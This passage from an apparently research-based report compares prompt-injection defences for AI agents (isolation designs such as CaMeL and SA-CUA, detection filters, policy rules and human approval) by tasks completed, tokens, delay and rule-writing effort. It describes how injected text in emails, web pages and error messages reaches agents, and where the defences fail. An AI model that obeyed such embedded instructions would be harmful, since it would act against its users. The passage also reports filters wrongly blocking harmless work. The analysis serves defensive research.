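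The paper reports that isolation keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated agent solved 62 within five attempts and 31, or 28%, on the first. Extra attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone before the next attempt. The reported gain for UI-TARS, a small model, also depends on repeated attempts. It solved 60 of 339 tasks without isolation, compared with 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts with isolation.

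Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested the CaMeL-based design on 36 OSWorld tasks in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. It completed 8.3% of them, compared with 58.3% for an undefended agent. Their own system, SA-CUA, completed 30.6% with one planner model and 38.9% with another, and none of their attacks on it succeeded.

SA-CUA lets the planner see the screen but masks everything except the parts it has reason to trust, such as menus and toolbars. If the planner needs a value from masked text, the system first uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, and then ordinary code compares the value with that expectation. If the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text and a forum post recommends one, SA-CUA can check the name against the planner's existing knowledge without exposing the planner to the post's arguments. But if the user asks for a laptop that meets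 some condition and the only evidence that it does is the seller's description, SA-CUA can't safely buy it.

Isolation can therefore work for these agents, but even SA-CUA failed between a third and a half of the tasks that the undefended agent completed.

### What the office assistant can do behind a fence

A fence that removes the agent's sending tools after it first reads untrusted content affects only some versions of the inbox task. The table compares a strict fence with one that still lets the agent email Dana, but no one else.

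| Request | All sending withdrawn | Dana-only tool kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me what the inbox says about the meeting | Works | Works |
| Send Dana the agenda, then check the inbox for replies | Works | Works |
| Read the inbox and send Dana a summary | Fails | Works |
| Send the summary to the organiser, whose address is in an email | Fails | Fails |
| Reply to everyone who asked a question | Fails | Fails |

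In the third case, the user can still read the summary and email it to Dana herself, so the fence adds a minute of work. The last two requests fail even with the narrower tool because the agent learns who the recipients are only after it has read the inbox. Such requests seem to be common on AgentDojo, where Costa and colleagues' plain agent completed half as many tasks under a similar rule.

### Ordinary text that filters block

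The false-positive rates in earlier sections range from 0.5% for one specialised detector to 82% for ShieldGemma on spam. None comes from a large sample of ordinary workplace email and web pages, and most studies instead measure how many fewer tasks the agent completes. Ma and colleagues found that with PIGuard or ProtectAI, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

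That loss gives a rough idea of how often the filters flag harmless text. Suppose each step of a task returns one text, any false alarm ruins the task, and false alarms are independent. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of texts, the share of tasks that survive n steps is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 steps, so losing a quarter to a half of them implies a loss rate per step, f, of between 8% and 18%. At the same rates, an agent should keep between 24% and 56% of its completions on AgentDyn's longer tasks. GPT-4o kept only about a fifth of its completions with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI. The filters probably caused the additional loss by mistaking helpful instructions for injections, as Li and colleagues concluded.

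PromptGuard interfered little with harmless tasks, but when it detected an injection it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. Task completion under attack fell from 55.5% to 20.8%, and most of the attacks that had worked without PromptGuard still succeeded.

Removing only the suspicious passage can leave the agent much more useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared PromptArmor, which has a language model find and delete injected instructions, with a small classifier. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with either defence, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on the same cases, and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks.

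### Time and computation

*ToolFence* (2026) timed several defences on 200 AgentDojo cases. An undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, which the paper attributes to repeated attempts at writing the program. The paper's own defence, also called ToolFence, took 10.3 seconds. It uses ordinary code to approve expected calls and consults a model only about the rest.

Other researchers have counted tokens, which largely determine the price of running a model.

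| Defence | Tokens used, relative to no defence | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, typical AgentDojo task | 2.8 times the input, 2.7 times the output | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Sanitizer, typical AgentDojo task | 0.5 times the input, 2.7 times the output | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| CaMeL-based computer use | 1.9 times | Foerster and colleagues |
| FIDES-based computer use | 29.6 times | Foerster and colleagues |
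| SA-CUA | 7.5 times, or 4.2 times with caching | Seip and colleagues |

The FIDES-based agent uses so many more tokens because it calls the planner again at every step, with the whole history in the prompt, whereas CaMeL plans once. These repeated calls let the planner adjust its next step. Most of SA-CUA's extra tokens come from long fixed instructions, and Seip and colleagues think training a model for the system could reduce them.

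Falling prices will make these ratios less important, but the delay will still matter to users. They may accept an 82-second wait for a report but not for a short email.

### Writing the rules

CaMeL requires hand-written policies, which worries Willison. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's access controls. Tallam and Miller expect a large organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Documenting each tool's output format is less work, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes it as a modest, one-time job.

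*LivePI* (2026) suggests that a narrow set of rules need not make an agent much less useful. The researchers protected OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with built-in rules and seven of their own, covering things like access to cryptocurrency wallets. None of the tested attacks then succeeded, and the defence interfered little with 123 ordinary tasks. But the researchers wrote the seven rules for the same environment in which they ran the attacks, whereas a company can't know in advance which rules it will need.

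More precise rules can also recover some of the lost tasks. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, which judges each input to a tool separately, so that a stricter rule can apply to an email's recipient than to its text. On three models, PACT matched CaMeL's perfect security score and completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks, though it still completed only 38–46% of them.

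### Approval requests in a working day

No one has published a count of how many approvals a working day would require, so this is a rough estimate. Suppose an office worker gives her assistant 30 tasks a day, and each involves two actions that send or change something. If she has to approve every such action, she will get 60 requests a day. Reading them properly, at 15 seconds each, will take her 15 minutes.

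If the assistant instead asked only when a policy refused a call, she would see about five requests a day. This assumes one request per refused task and the refusal rate in the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, where CaMeL refused at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks.

Coding agents act more often. Someone who runs 20 tasks a day, each with 25 tool calls, would get 100 approval requests a day if one call in five changes something. Few people would read that many carefully.

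Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. The agent would read public data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and need stronger approval to send email or money. SA-CUA tries to avoid interruptions by asking only at the start. If the request is too vague for the system to verify the values it will need, the user has to make it more specific before the agent begins.

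### What current products use

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos in May 2026, McKerchar claimed that no mainstream agent harness had adopted the dual-LLM pattern or CaMeL. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

Anthropic's own description of Claude Code supports this, because the model that chooses the tool calls also reads the outside text. The same is true of OpenAI's Codex, which isn't on McKerchar's list. For the other four products, the only evidence is McKerchar's statement, and any of them may have changed since May.

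Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft between them document defences that reduce an agent's usefulness less: injection-resistant training, detectors, optional spotlighting, action checks and human review. McKerchar says most harnesses also include a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the agent can reach, but that users often have to switch it on. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs for its work.

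The tasks in AgentDyn suggest why a coding product would avoid isolation. In one, an attempt to upload code fails, and the error message includes instructions to download the latest version first or overwrite it. Programmers expect an agent to read such a message and respond. Training interferes much less with this kind of work. When Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest cases on Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's standard safeguards, the model resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. This is weak evidence of security, because with only ten cases the attack success rate could still be as high as 31%. But customers notice failed tasks every day, and most will never knowingly see an attack.

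### Whether the cost is falling

Isolation does seem to reduce usefulness less when the model is better. In the industrial maintenance tasks of *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, running CaMeL in each agent lowered usefulness by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Those two differed widely. GPT-5.5 lost about 5 points, while Fable 5 lost 21, more than the much older GPT-4.1. SA-CUA also hid fewer trustworthy web page elements unnecessarily when a stronger model wrote its masking rules, with the share falling from 77% to 56%.

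This trend doesn't hold for filters, because even a more capable agent can't use text that a filter has deleted. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, more than GPT-4o, but it completed only 13.3% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI.

For isolation, the future cost depends on two quantities. Let d be the share of an agent's current work in which the steps come from text the planner may not read, and r the share of the remaining work that an isolated agent still completes. Then

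share of usefulness kept = (1 − d) × r.

Better planning raises r but leaves d unchanged. To measure r, researchers could run one isolation design, with its policies on, across several generations of a company's models. They would give each model one attempt at every task and compare its results with those of the same model undefended. They should also record approval requests, waiting time and the hours spent writing rules. Measuring d would require records of what people ask agents to do, which only the companies that run the agents have.

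If d were 6%, roughly the share of AgentDojo tasks that need replanning, and r were 95%, an isolated agent would keep 89% of its usefulness. If d were 40% and r stayed at 95%, it would keep 57%. Perfect planning (r = 100%) would raise that only to 60%.
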